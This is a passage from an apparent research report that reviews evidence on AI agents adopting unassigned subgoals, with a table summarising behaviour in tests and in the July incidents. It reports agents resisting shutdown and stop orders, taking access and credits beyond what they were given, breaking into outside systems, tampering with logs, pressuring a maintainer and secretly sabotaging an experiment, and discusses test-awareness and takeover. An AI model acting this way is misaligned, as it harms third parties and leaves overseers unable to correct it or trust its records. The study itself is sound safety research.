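How often models say that they might be in a test varies widely between studies. In *Instrumental Choices*, models clearly said so in 11 of the 1,680 runs, and they took the shortcut in one of those 11. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro said so in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspicion affected its behavior. Researchers can count only the suspicions that models express, so the true numbers may be higher.

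### The evidence for each subgoal

| Subgoal | Behaviour in tests | Behaviour in the July incidents | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking another team's credits; acquiring unneeded access | Pooling work; breaking into outside systems | Finishing a task or passing a test |
| Threat removal | None against a rival | None against a rival | No case to explain |
| Reducing interference | Avoiding shutdown; rejecting stop orders; sabotaging an experiment | Tampering with logs; putting pressure on a maintainer | Finishing a task, distrusting an order or objecting to a plan |

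The evidence is strongest for small gains in capability and for getting around people who stand in the way of a task. Both behaviors fit the claim that agents adopt useful subgoals nobody gave them. The low rates of such behavior in ordinary work fit Thorstad's reply that an agent's other values may stop it from pursuing every useful subgoal.

There is almost no evidence for threat removal, but the tests rarely gave a model a rival that could defeat or replace it, so this lack of evidence means little. Payne's models escalated nuclear crises while playing national leaders in a game. Peer preservation suggests the opposite of threat removal, because an agent that saw other AI systems as future rivals would have less reason to protect them. Peer preservation could still be a problem, since people may want one AI system to help them shut down another.

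None of these agents made a lasting bid for control. An agent that wanted long-term power would probably keep what it had gained after its task ended, or sacrifice success at the task for a stronger position later. The models in the shutdown experiments stopped resisting once they had finished their work. The Hugging Face agents coordinated for days, but their aim was a better score. Leaving instructions for other agents comes slightly closer to a lasting bid for control, but those instructions were also aimed at the test that those agents were taking.

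An agent can cause serious harm without wanting lasting control. If it breaks into a company to pass a test, it does the same damage as an agent that breaks in to gain a foothold. The distinction could also become less reassuring as tasks get longer. An agent told to keep a business growing for five years would have an unfinished task the whole time, and so a constant reason to gather resources and avoid interruption.

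Even if the models were inclined to seek dominance, these tests could have revealed little about it. *SysAdmin* allowed at most 25 steps per task, and no model in any of these studies had a realistic chance of taking over the world. Tarsney's results suggest that an agent with such a chance could behave differently. A model may therefore pass every current test because seeking control in these tests would gain it nothing.
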